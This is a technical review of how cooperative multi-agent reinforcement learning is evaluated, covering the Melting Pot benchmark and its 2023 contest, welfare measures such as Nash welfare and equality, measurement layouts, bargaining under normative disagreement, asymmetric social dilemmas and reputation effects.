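Agents that learn together can end up able to cooperate only with each other. In their 2021 paper on Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues compare this to a problem for a maker of self-driving cars, which doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and can't choose how everyone else drives. A test for this needs drivers the cars have never met and a score that includes what happens to those drivers. Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners, but its main score doesn't include what happens to those partners.

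### The Melting Pot protocol

Researchers can train the focal population (the agents under test) in a game's substrate as much as they like before the test scenarios add the background population. Either group may be the larger one, depending on the scenario.

In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the scenarios test whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents join, such as free riders in Clean Up. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and have to adapt to the others' behavior. For example, Agapiou and colleagues describe an Allelopathic Harvest scenario in which four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve background agents that plant green ones. The visitors are too few to change the crop, so they do best to accept green berries.

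The benchmark fills each focal place by drawing at random from the focal population, and it can draw the same agent more than once. This penalises a fixed division of labour. Suppose a team trains seven agents for Clean Up, two that always clean and five that always eat. A random draw of seven from this population would include fewer than two cleaners 36% of the time. Agents that switch between the two jobs according to what the others are doing are safer. The 2021 version of Melting Pot also had a universalization mode, which fills every place with copies of one agent. An agent that only eats would earn very little in this mode, because none of its copies would clean.

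Melting Pot's designers build the background agents, or bots, in three steps:

1. They decide how a bot should behave and reward it for the matching events in the game, such as cleaning a square of river. This is much easier than what the focal agents have to do, which is to learn from images and the game's ordinary rewards.
2. They train the bot, often alongside agents that play for the ordinary rewards, so that it meets behaviour like that of the focal agents.
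3. They run 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and reject any bot that doesn't behave as intended.

For more complicated behaviour, the designers train one network to pursue several goals and write a short script that switches between them. One such bot cleans the river only when other players are cleaning. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, some bots cooperate until others have defected on them a set number of times, and then defect for the rest of the episode. These bots cover only the kinds of partner the designers thought of. Researchers can find less predictable partners by pairing agents from separate training runs.

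To compare scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues rescale the main score, the focal agents' average return, so that the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst is often an agent that acts at random, and the best is often an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. The rescaled scores can be misleading. In Coins, random play earns such a large negative return that every trained agent looks good, although none learned to cooperate. For example, if random play earned −100, mutual defection 0 and the best agent 10, defectors would score 0.91. In one Clean Up scenario, the exploiter did no better than random play, so it gave no useful upper limit. Studies should therefore report the raw returns alongside the rescaled ones.

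### The 2021 result on collective reward

Leibo and colleagues used the first version of the protocol to test three learning algorithms, each in a selfish and a prosocial form. The prosocial agents, which trained on the group's average return, often did worse with strangers than the selfish agents did. In Stag Hunt in the Matrix, for instance, the prosocial forms of two algorithms did about as well in training as the selfish forms but scored closer to random play in the test. The prosocial agents had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play.

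Agapiou and colleagues later tested retuned algorithms on more scenarios. They again found that selfish agents did better overall, but prosocial agents now did best in several games, including Stag Hunt in the Matrix and the Open version of Commons Harvest.

Both comparisons rank agents by focal return, so an agent that helps strangers at its own expense scores lower. In the 2021 tests, the background players earned more on average when they met prosocial agents.

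### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a contest in which more than 100 teams tried to maximise this score. The contest used Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms and Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena. To reduce the computation needed for training, the organisers let teams shrink each image from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11, after finding that this made no significant difference to performance.

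| Phase | Teams | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 73 | 22 public | 4 | 8 |
| Practice | 23 | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 8 |
| Final | 23 | all 51 held-out | 80 | 8 |

In the final phase, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and its best one counted. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues note in *Beyond the high score* (2025) that eight weaker submissions were run for only 20 episodes per scenario. Teams could also adjust their agents to some of the scenarios before the final test, because they received scores on 12 of the 51 during the ten-day practice phase, although they never saw the bots' code.

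The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but they ranked teams by focal return alone. The winning entry used no learning. It was a set of hand-written rules for each game:

- In Clean Up, the agents lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest ate apples. A cleaner would also go off to eat if it had recently seen enough other players in the water.
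- In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, they went for the red "defect" tokens and took green ones only when no red ones were in sight.
- In Territory, they began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of paint. Any neighbour that didn't do the same had to be an outsider. From step 70 at the latest, they broke through walls to take unclaimed or outsiders' territory.

Agents could not send messages in the contest, but in Territory the focal agents could recognise each other by their opening moves. In one contest video, two focal agents removed the only background player and then shared the territory. In a Clean Up scenario, the background players would start cleaning after a focal agent did. The focal agents used their line-up to recognise each other, got the background players to clean, and then only ate.

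Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low ones, most of all when the agents followed hand-written rules. Trivedi and colleagues draw three lessons:

1. Hand-written policies fitted themselves to the focal score more closely than trained ones. The organisers had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and they hadn't planned for hand-written rules.
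2. The top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others. Ranking teams on each game separately would have prevented this. The final scenarios may also have been too similar to the public ones.
3. Several measures of social welfare would have done more to discourage antisocial behaviour than focal return alone.

Banning hand-written rules would not have been enough. One team trained its agents with a cooperative learning method and also had them paint particular walls at the start of Territory so that they could recognise each other. Another team's training reward for Territory included 1 point for eliminating an agent and 0.75 for capturing a wall. Both teams were trying to win, and harming outsiders raised their scores.

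### What different welfare measures reward

A game with two focal agents and one outsider shows the flaw. Suppose policy A gives the focal agents 10 each and the outsider 0, while policy B gives all three players 8. A scores higher on focal return, by 10 to 8 per agent. B scores higher on total welfare, by 24 to 20, because switching from B to A raises the focal agents' combined return by 4 but lowers the outsider's by 8.

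Harming the outsider can still raise total welfare if the focal agents gain enough. In the table below, policy C also leaves the outsider with nothing, yet it has a higher total than B. Policy D gives the focal agents more than the outsider, but the outsider still earns a reasonable amount. Bold marks the best result on each measure.

| Measure | A: 10, 10, 0 | B: 8, 8, 8 | C: 14, 14, 0 | D: 12, 12, 6 |
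|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal return | 10 | 8 | **14** | 12 |
| Outsider's return | 0 | **8** | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 24 | 28 | **30** |
| Equality | 0.67 | **1.00** | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Worst-off player | 0 | **8** | 0 | 6 |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 8 | 0 | **9.5** |

Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, $(R_1R_2\cdots R_N)^{1/N}$. It rises when anyone gains, but it is 0 if any player gets nothing. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

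$$E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}.$$

Equality should never be the only score, because a group in which everyone earns 1 gets the same equality score as policy B. The formula can also give values below 0 when some returns are negative. For example, two agents with returns of 10 and −9 would have an equality of −8.5. Leibo and colleagues avoid this by counting negative returns as zero, but that hides the difference between an agent that earned nothing and one that received large penalties. They also describe the measure as 0 when one player gets everything, but the formula gives $1/N$, or 0.14 with seven players.

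Total, Nash and worst-off welfare belong to one family. *FairDICE* (2025) adds up a function of each agent's return:

$$\sum_i\frac{R_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},\qquad\text{or}\quad \sum_i\ln R_i\ \text{ when }\alpha=1.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the total. At $\alpha = 1$, it ranks outcomes the same way as Nash welfare, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the worst-off player counts. Policy B overtakes policy D only when $\alpha$ passes about 4, so preferring B means giving a lot of extra weight to the worst-off player. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists another compromise, a weighted average of the returns with the largest weights on the lowest ones.

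The choice of measure can determine which method scores best. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of five agents with different social preferences in Clean Up. Some agents could see their partners' rewards, while others had to estimate them from their partners' behavior.

| | Agents that valued others' rewards and could see them | Inequity-averse agents that estimated others' rewards |
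|---|---|---|
| Apples collected | 1,530 | about 12% fewer |
| Poorest agent | earned nothing | earned about as much as the rest |
| Division of cleaning | the two poorest did 96% | about a fifth each |
| Nash welfare | 70 | 270 |

Someone who looked only at the apples would choose the first group, in which two agents work for the other three.

Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes before they compute these measures, and the order matters. Suppose two agents take turns at an unpaid job, so each earns 10 in one episode and 0 in the next. The worst-off return is 0 in every episode, but each agent averages 5. Averaging first counts taking turns as fair, which is usually right but would be wrong for a fishing crew that couldn't survive a season without income.

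Nash welfare also has a technical problem with returns that are zero or negative. For returns of zero or more, Mohamed and colleagues use

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac1N\sum_i\ln(1+R_i)\Big)-1,$$

and in Escape Room, where agents can lose reward, they first add 5 to every return. Adding 1 inside the logarithm keeps one zero from wiping out the whole score, but it makes the result depend on the unit of reward. With apples worth 1 point, returns of 10, 10 and 0 score 3.9 and beat three returns of 3, which score 3.0. If the same apples were worth 10 points, the scores would be 20.7 and 30, and the order would reverse. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, instead measure each player's gain from its lowest possible payoff. This works well when the payoffs come from a small table, but in a grid world the lowest possible return may be hard to find.

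The measures don't always conflict. Cobben and colleagues tested language models in 1,535 two-player scenarios, and total, worst-off and Nash welfare picked the same best outcome in 90% of them. All the disagreements came from Chicken, where the total can be the same whether both players cooperate or one gives way to the other. But every game in that benchmark is symmetric, with two players who each make a single choice. None has a split like the one between cleaners and eaters, which makes the measures disagree in Clean Up.

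These measures cover only what agents receive. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) criticises using Nash welfare by default because it does not reflect whether agents had an equal say in the decision. This objection matters most for tests of voting or contracts, where one agent may write the terms for everybody.

### Sustainability, peace and harm to outsiders

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) argue in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that no single number can describe a group with mixed motives. They measure total return, equality, sustainability (the average time step at which agents collect rewards) and peace (the average number of agents not timed out by another agent's beam).

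Their experiment shows why the extra measures are useful. In a game like Commons Harvest, agents began by acting at random and left plenty of apples. As they learned to harvest faster, they stripped the map and ended up collecting less than half as many apples as at the start. Total return and sustainability later recovered because the agents were shooting each other. Each hit took a competitor out of the game for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any one time. The peace measure had fallen, and without it the recovery could look as if the agents had learned restraint.

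Sustainability is easy to misread too. In an episode of 1,000 steps, steady harvesting scores about 500, but agents that collected nothing until the last 100 steps and then stripped the map would score about 950. Counting the patches still alive at the end would distinguish the two cases.

Measuring harm to outsiders requires a baseline, because a background player may earn little in a difficult scenario whoever it meets. One solution is to run the same scenario with members of the background population in the focal places. If the outsider in the earlier example earned 6 in that run, policy A would reduce its reward by 6 and policy B would increase it by 2.

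A focal agent that lowers the background players' returns is not always at fault. Some Territory scenarios include bots that attack, and a focal agent that defends itself will reduce their returns. Sanctioning a free rider has the same effect. Studies should therefore report the background players' returns for each scenario and describe how those players behave. *M3-BENCH* measures exploitation by language-model agents more directly, as the rate at which an agent takes advantage of a partner that cooperates.

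Total return and the worst-off player's return are good main results for a test of an incentive method, reported alongside the outsiders' gain or loss. Researchers should choose these measures before training, since each tends to favour different methods. Publishing every agent's return in every episode also helps, because readers can then calculate other measures themselves.

### Measurement layouts

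Even a good welfare measure doesn't show why an entry did well. An agent may score highly in Clean Up because it reciprocates or because it finds apples quickly. Tešić and colleagues tried to separate such explanations for the contest entries using a measurement layout. This is a statistical model that estimates several abilities from an entry's scores and from labels for what each scenario requires.

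The contest's organisers had labelled the 51 scenarios for 16 demands, such as reciprocity and forgiveness, each either present or absent. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of them. For each entry, the model estimates an ability $\theta_j$ for every demand $j$, and a base chance $\rho$ that applies wherever a demand is absent. If $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when scenario $i$ has demand $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the expected score $\Lambda_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

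$$\Lambda_i=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\lambda_{ij},\qquad \lambda_{ij}=(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho+\delta_{ij}\,\theta_j.$$

Because the model multiplies the factors, an entry can't make up for a missing ability simply by being good at something the scenario doesn't require. These are the estimates for the contest's winning entry and for one of the entries from Team 5:

| Estimate | Winner (Team 1) | Team 5 entry |
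|---|---|---|
| Playing as a visitor | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Forgiveness | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Teaching | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Following a convention | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Time pressure | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.80 |

In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the model predicts a score of 0.29 for the winner and 0.22 for the Team 5 entry. In a scenario that demands only reciprocity, it predicts 0.14 for the winner and 0.19 for the Team 5 entry. The difference between the two entries on reciprocity is well outside the model's margin of error, but the differences on teaching and prosocial newcomers are not.

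Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance, $\rho$, as the probability of success when a scenario has no demands, but their formula gives that probability as $\rho^7$ because each of the seven absent demands contributes a factor of $\rho$. The gap between 0.84 and 0.80 therefore corresponds to a larger gap in expected scores.

Higher-scoring entries generally had higher base chances, so they did best in scenarios that demanded no prosocial skill. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading teams, including some that trained their agents, gained much of their advantage there. This is plausible given how the winner played, but the base chances are weak evidence for it. Many of the demands are rare, so the base chance $\rho$ enters most predictions several times, and any entry with a high average score will tend to have a high $\rho$. The winner's low estimate for reciprocity is more informative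 because it comes from the scenarios that require reciprocity.

The hand-made labels limit what the estimates can show. The labels for teaching and sanctioning mark the same scenarios, so the "teaching" ability could just as well be skill at sanctioning. The labels for time pressure, partner choice and ostracism also coincide with one another. The "visitor" label only records that the focal agents are in the minority, which is not a skill. After removing duplicates, Tešić and colleagues kept only the demands that were associated with lower scores. This makes sense for a measure of difficulty, but it may have discarded abilities that mattered. They also left the game out of the model, so if a label appears mostly in Clean Up scenarios, its estimate will partly reflect how well the entry plays Clean Up.

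For most entries, the model predicted scores better than the entry's average did, and slightly worse than black-box methods that do not estimate abilities. Tešić and colleagues interpret an entry's profile only if the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in its scores. However, these predictions were not tested on new scenarios. Most entries had 16 scores for each scenario, each an average over five episodes, and the model learned from 653 of the 816 scores. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, at least one scenario must have had scores in both the training and test data. With a random split, nearly every scenario would.

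A new benchmark could avoid most of these problems by designing scenarios in matched pairs. In Clean Up, for example, one scenario could have bots that clean only if others do, and the other could have bots that clean equally often whatever others do. If both scenarios used the same map and the same number of focal agents, a difference in an entry's behaviour between them would be much better evidence of reciprocity than a label added afterwards. The designers could repeat the pair in several games and keep some whole pairs out of the data used to fit the model.

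The organisers planned the next contest around language-model agents in Concordia, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on it.

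## Adding unequal positions and disagreement over fair terms

In most of the environments described so far, nobody disputes what cooperation would look like. In Clean Up somebody has to clean the river, and in Coins each player should leave the other's coins alone. Real parties often agree that they should cooperate but disagree about the terms. Farmers who share an irrigation canal may all want it repaired, but those with small fields want to divide the cost by acreage and those with large fields want equal shares. The parties are also rarely in equal positions. For example, the farmer at the head of the canal gets water first. Few benchmarks include disagreement over terms or unequal positions.

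### Bargaining problems and normative disagreement

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can gain without another losing. The paper's simplest example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky.

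| | Second player picks Bach | Second player picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player can gain by breaking an agreement, so this is not a social dilemma. But the players can still fail to agree if one insists on Bach because it gives the larger total, 5 rather than 4, and the other insists on Stravinsky because it wants equality. If neither gives way, both get 0 in every round, which is worse by either principle.

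Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, meaning that independently trained agents follow different but defensible principles for choosing among agreements. Some agreements are not defensible, such as (1, 11) if the alternative were (15, 10). No impartial principle would support (1, 11), because it has a lower total, more inequality and a poorer worst-off player.

The disputes in existing benchmarks are milder. When the players coordinate, Melting Pot's Bach or Stravinsky gives them rewards of (3, 2) or (2, 3), and Battle of the Colors, a grid game in *VS-Bench* (2025), gives them (2, 1) or (1, 2). Both games are symmetric, so tossing a coin or taking turns is fair under every impartial principle. They test whether agents can settle into taking turns, but not whether they can handle a partner with a different idea of fairness.

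A coin toss in the lopsided game gives an expected (3, 1.5), which has the highest Nash welfare. It also satisfies the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its highest possible payoff (here three quarters). But the coin toss is now a third option to argue over, and a party that cares about the total or about equality has a reason to reject it. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that one side may favour the Nash solution and the other Kalai-Smorodinsky, even when everyone knows all the payoffs. The two solutions differ if the 4 in the table is raised to 5. Bach is then chosen two thirds of the time under the Nash solution and six times in eleven under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

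That small change also fixes a weakness of the example. If we double the second player's rewards in the original game, the agreements become (4, 2) and (2, 4). These have the same total and the same gap between players, so maximizing the total no longer conflicts with equality. The original conflict therefore depends on assuming that a point is worth the same to both players. With 5 in place of 4, no change of units makes the game symmetric.

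### Why joint training hides the dispute

Researchers usually test agents in self-play, with the partners they trained with. Two agents that learn together in the lopsided game earn nothing until one of them gives way. By the end of training they have normally settled on an agreement and score well, but their score doesn't show whether another pair trained the same way settled on a different agreement.

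Cross-play reveals this by pairing agents from separate training runs. The term comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), which dealt with fully cooperative games. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn in self-play to swerve left or right, then crash half the time when they meet robots from other runs. Any shared rule would solve this problem because the makers don't care which side the robots choose, but in a bargaining problem the makers want different rules.

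Suppose there are $S$ training runs, and $\pi_i^k$ is the policy that run $k$ produced for player $i$. Player $i$'s average returns in self-play and cross-play are

$$\text{SP}_i=\frac1S\sum_k V_i(\pi_1^k,\pi_2^k),\qquad \text{XP}_i=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{k\neq l}V_i(\pi_1^k,\pi_2^l).$$

These adapt the formulas in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026), where all players share one reward. With mixed motives, each player needs a separate average, because a single figure would not show which players gave way.

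In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft from the same project, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues measured the difference over 40 training runs of the lopsided game. They used LOLA, the opponent-shaping method from the section on incentives, and a form of tit-for-tat in which agents learn to maximise a chosen welfare function and punish a partner that departs from it. One version of tit-for-tat maximised the total payoff, and the other maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality.

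| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both for the total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both for equality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | none | 0.00, 0.00 |

LOLA agents have no stated principle, yet they lost half their combined return when they met agents from other runs. Some runs had settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on alternating. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from separate runs kept cooperating. Tit-for-tat agents with different principles never agreed and got nothing, regardless of which player held which principle. This happened even when the first player insisted on equality and the second on the larger total, so that each was pressing for the outcome that favoured the other.

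The table also shows that a cross-play test of bargaining has to vary the agents' principle of fairness as well as the random seed. In the lopsided game, tit-for-tat agents that all maximised the total payoff lost about 3% of it when paired across runs, but lost all of it when paired with agents that aimed for equality. Wolski and colleagues found that pairing different seeds was a fair substitute for pairing different developers' implementations of one algorithm (average scores were 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 across implementations), but their game, Yokai, is fully cooperative.

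### A grid-world version

To check that the problem was not limited to a payoff table, Stastny and colleagues built an asymmetric bargaining version of Coins. Two coins appear at once, a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin. The players can take the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can take the Disagreement coin. The players' total reward is highest if they always take the Cooperation coin. Under a principle that favours equality, the player who benefits less can sometimes take the Disagreement coin without retaliation, but a total-maximising partner treats this as defection and punishes it.

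They scored each pair of policies $\pi$ by the principle that put it in the best light:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\max_{w}\frac{w(\pi)-w(\pi^d)}{\max_{\pi'}w(\pi')-w(\pi^d)},$$

where $w$ ranges over the welfare functions in the experiment and $\pi^d$ is the outcome when cooperation fails. Pairs that both maximised the total scored 0.82, and pairs that both wanted equality scored 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 with the principles assigned one way round and 0.92 with them swapped. The likely reason is that the low score comes from the assignment in which each player's principle favours itself. In the other, a player who could claim the Disagreement coin doesn't ask for it.

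The score does not favour any of the listed principles, but it can penalise a compromise between them. If the list contains only total and worst-off welfare, the coin toss in the lopsided game scores 0.9, while either extreme scores 1. The list should also include the compromise principles.

These experiments show that disagreement can destroy cooperation, but not how often this would happen. The researchers chose the principles, and in the lopsided game they discarded runs where an agent meant to maximise the total learned the equal outcome, so that the agents' labels matched their behaviour. A study measuring the failure rate among independent developers should keep such runs.

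### Flexible agents can be exploited

One remedy is an agent that accepts more than one principle. Stastny and colleagues call such policies norm-adaptive. When a partner behaves unexpectedly, their agent first checks whether the behaviour fits another principle on its list. If it does, the agent draws a principle again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the failing assignment in Coins, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the equality-favouring agent was norm-adaptive, and to 0.91 when the total-maximising agent was.

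Flexibility also has a drawback. In the earlier draft by Stastny and colleagues, the players in the lopsided game announce which principles they accept, then draw one at random from those they all accept.

| | Second accepts either | Second insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| **First accepts either** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First insists on the total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the second party is flexible, the first earns 4 by insisting and 3 by being flexible. If the first is flexible, the second earns 2 by insisting and 1.5 by being flexible. These payoffs have the same order as in Chicken, so letting the agents talk has moved the conflict to the choice of how flexible to be. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports the same pattern in a similar game. When two agents of one human-like type played each other, each held to its preferred outcome and earned 0. Against learning agents,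 that type won because the learners adapted to it.

Unexploitable agents are also limited in what they can achieve. In equilibrium, neither party can gain by changing only its own policy. So if the second party's policy is in equilibrium at (2, 2), the first party can earn at most 2 against it. Likewise, the second party can earn at most 1 against a first-party policy in equilibrium at (4, 1). When each insists on the agreement it prefers, they can therefore get at most (2, 1). Stastny and colleagues state a bound of this kind for every pairing, but the equilibrium argument supports the bound only when each side holds the principle that favours that side.

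### Unequal rewards and abilities

Parties can agree on a principle and still differ in what they gain from cooperating, what they give up to do so and what they can do to others. *Fairness over Equality* calls a sequential social dilemma asymmetric when at least one of the four payoffs, $R$, $S$, $T$ or $P$, differs between agents and each agent still faces the dilemma. It tests two versions of Coins and two of Harvest, a ten-agent game related to Commons Harvest.

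| Game | Difference between the two types | What selfish agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, rewards | A coin is worth 0.5 to one player and 1.5 to the other | Took every coin and averaged zero |
| Coins, effects | When one player takes its partner's coin, only that player's colour appears for 25 steps | The player with this effect earned less |
| Harvest, rewards | An apple is worth 0.5 to five agents and 1.5 to five | Low-reward agents fired their beams more |
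| Harvest, power | Five agents have a wider beam | Wide-beam agents removed others more effectively |

The second row shows designers that an apparent advantage may not help the player who has it. A selfish player who could control which coins appeared filled the room with coins of its own colour, and its partner took most of them. Whether a difference helps or hurts has to be measured, so the study's Schelling diagrams have separate curves for each type of player. Defecting gave every type a higher reward in both Harvest and Coins.

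Inequity aversion did badly in Harvest when rewards differed between agents. Even if all ten agents picked apples at the same rate, one every ten steps, each low-reward agent would lose at least 1.5 per step to envy under the study's settings while earning 0.05 from apples. In the experiment, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the apples to the others. Stopping didn't help them avoid the penalty, since eating would have narrowed the gap. The penalty was probably so much larger than the reward from apples that the agents couldn't learn from that reward.

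Agents with a 45° social value orientation, which prefer equal shares, had a more direct incentive to do harm. High-reward and low-reward agents fired equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Low-reward agents were apparently targeting them, because removing a richer agent makes the shares more equal.

*Fairness over Equality* makes three changes to both methods. It rescales each agent's running total of rewards, $e_i$, to that agent's own range so far,

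$$\hat e_i=\frac{e_i-e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max}-e_i^{\min}},$$

it gives each type its own weight on the social penalty, and it has agents learn about others' rewards only from those they can see, who also pass on what they know about the rest. With all three changes, agents in the unequal-reward version of Coins learned to collect only their own colour, and the targeted firing in Harvest disappeared.

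The study doesn't test the changes separately, so it can't show which one caused the results. The weights, which the researchers set by hand, are a plausible cause. For inequity aversion in Coins, they were 4 for the low-reward player and 12 for the high-reward player. The third change also assumes that agents report their rewards honestly, which a selfish agent might not do.

Rescaling relies on a disputed standard of fairness. It treats agents as equal when each is equally far up its own reward range, much as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does. An agent whose rewards have always been low therefore counts as well off at the top of its low range. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) instead present a method that aims to give every agent the same return, even when their positions are unequal. They modify SocialJax so that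 one colour of coin appears more often, or so that some agents start nearer the waste in Clean Up or the apples in Harvest. Cross-play between agents from the two projects would be a good test, since each group would be fair by its own standard.

Kim and Sycara also exclude gifts from their measure of fairness because a gift is not part of the task's reward. By that measure, a cleaner counts as badly treated even if the apple-pickers pay it well. Net reward is the better measure for testing contracts or payments, with task reward reported beside it.

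### What Melting Pot's roles supply

Agapiou and colleagues made unequal positions possible in Melting Pot 2.0 by giving each player a role, which determines what it can observe and do. The designer chooses how many players have each role. In Daycare, a child that goes 200 steps without eating has a tantrum, and the parent earns nothing until it ends, so the weaker player has some leverage. Fruit Market comes closer to bargaining over terms, because apple farmers and banana farmers can both gain from trade at many different prices.

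Melting Pot's scenarios test disagreement over fair terms less than they could. In Bach or Stravinsky, a focal player who meets a stubborn bot scores best by giving way, and a lone farmer who joins an established market should trade at the going price. These scenarios test whether an agent can recognise a convention and adapt to it. Because the bots no longer learn, an agent can't gain by holding out for better terms. The main score is an average over the focal players, so it also doesn't show whether one role got nearly all the reward.

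### When a symmetric game is enough

A reasonable reply is that simple symmetric games isolate causes better. If cooperation fails among unequal agents with different principles, the cause might be selfishness, envy, a dispute over terms or a weak learner, while a failure in symmetric Coins has fewer possible causes.

This reply holds for a first test of whether an incentive changes selfish behaviour, and for systems in which one developer trains every agent and the agents are interchangeable. It doesn't hold when a study makes claims about separate owners or unequal parties. For example, inequity aversion works in the symmetric version of Harvest but not when apples are worth more to some agents. Testing only the symmetric game would not have shown this.

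A game can also be simple without being symmetric. The asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky has four cells and no incentive to defect, so selfishness can't explain why agents fail at it. The best design adds one difference at a time and keeps the symmetric game as the control.

### What to vary and what to record

Most of these differences need only small changes to existing games.

| Difference | How to add it | What to record |
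|---|---|---|
| Gains from an agreement | Change the rewards for one role | Which agreement each pair reached, and each role's return |
| Cost of contributing | Start some agents farther from the river in Clean Up | Cleaning and return by role |
| Power over others | Widen one role's beam | Who removed whom |
| Fallback without agreement | Pay one side something when talks fail | Failures, and gains over the fallback |
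| Idea of fairness | Train agents on different welfare functions | Results for every pairing of principles |

The fallback deserves more attention, because much real bargaining power comes from being able to walk away. If the first player in the lopsided game received 1 without an agreement, the Nash solution would be to play Bach three quarters of the time instead of half.

Allelopathic Harvest would make a larger test if its two groups, which are currently symmetric, were made unequal. Suppose a red berry were worth 4 to agents that prefer red and 0.5 to agents that prefer green, with the value of green berries unchanged. Under the same assumptions as before, an all-red map would give about 302 to each agent that prefers red and 38 to each that prefers green. An all-green map would give them about 76 and 151. The all-red map has the higher total, but the all-green map gives more to whichever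 group is worse off.

Cross-play adds little compute. A two-player study with two principles and eight training runs for each has 16 runs and 256 possible pairings, none of which needs more training. Wolski and colleagues recommend using each run only once when calculating a confidence interval, because pairings that share a run are not independent. They also discard agents that play badly even with their own partners. In a bargaining game, this filter should remove only agents that fail to reach any agreement.

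A study should also test each pair of players with their seats swapped. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), eleven of twelve pairings of language models in Bach or Stravinsky settled mostly or entirely on the outcome the first seat preferred, whichever model sat there. Without the swap, the experimenters could have mistaken the seat's advantage for the model's skill. The study should also report the share of pairs that reached each agreement and the share that reached none, because an average can hide these differences. LOLA's average cross-play result of (1.30, 0.70), for example, combines pairs that agreed with pairs that kept clashing.

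## Adding reputation, norms, institutions and competitive pressure

Farmers who share a canal rely on more than goodwill. Others hear about a farmer who takes too much water, the neighbours complain, a committee issues fines, and a farm that loses money for long enough closes. Most established grid worlds leave out these pressures, and the experiments that add them often let them run without taking any reward from the agents.

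### Reputation

People contribute more to a shared job when others can see who did what, partly because a bad record makes others less willing to deal with them. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* compared 120 people with 120 trained agents playing Clean Up in groups of five. Players in the identifiable condition could tell each other apart and knew how much each had cleaned, while those in the anonymous condition mostly lacked this information.

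The experimenters gave the agents a concern for reputation. On top of its apples, agent $i$ received

$$-\alpha\max(\bar c-c_i,0)-\beta\max(c_i-\bar c,0),$$

where $c_i$ is how much pollution it had cleaned and $\bar c$ is the group's average. With $\alpha$ around 2.7 and $\beta$ around 0.18, cleaning less than the average cost about 15 times as much as cleaning more than the average by the same amount.

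Agents and people changed in the same directions when others could identify them. The percentages below are partial eta squared values, calculated from the study's F-statistics. They estimate how much of the variation the condition explains, after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis.

| Measure | Change when identifiable | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | More | 78% | 39% |
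| Group return | Higher | 87% | 22% |
| Dividing the river into territories | Less | 58% | 31% |
| Taking turns to clean | More | 71% | 9% |

The model predicted what people would do but overestimated how consistently they would do it, especially for turn-taking. The agents' extra cleaning is unsurprising because they were penalised for cleaning too little. Their turn-taking is better evidence for the model because the reward has no term for taking turns. However, the reward does push all five agents towards equal shares, and taking turns is an easy way to get them.

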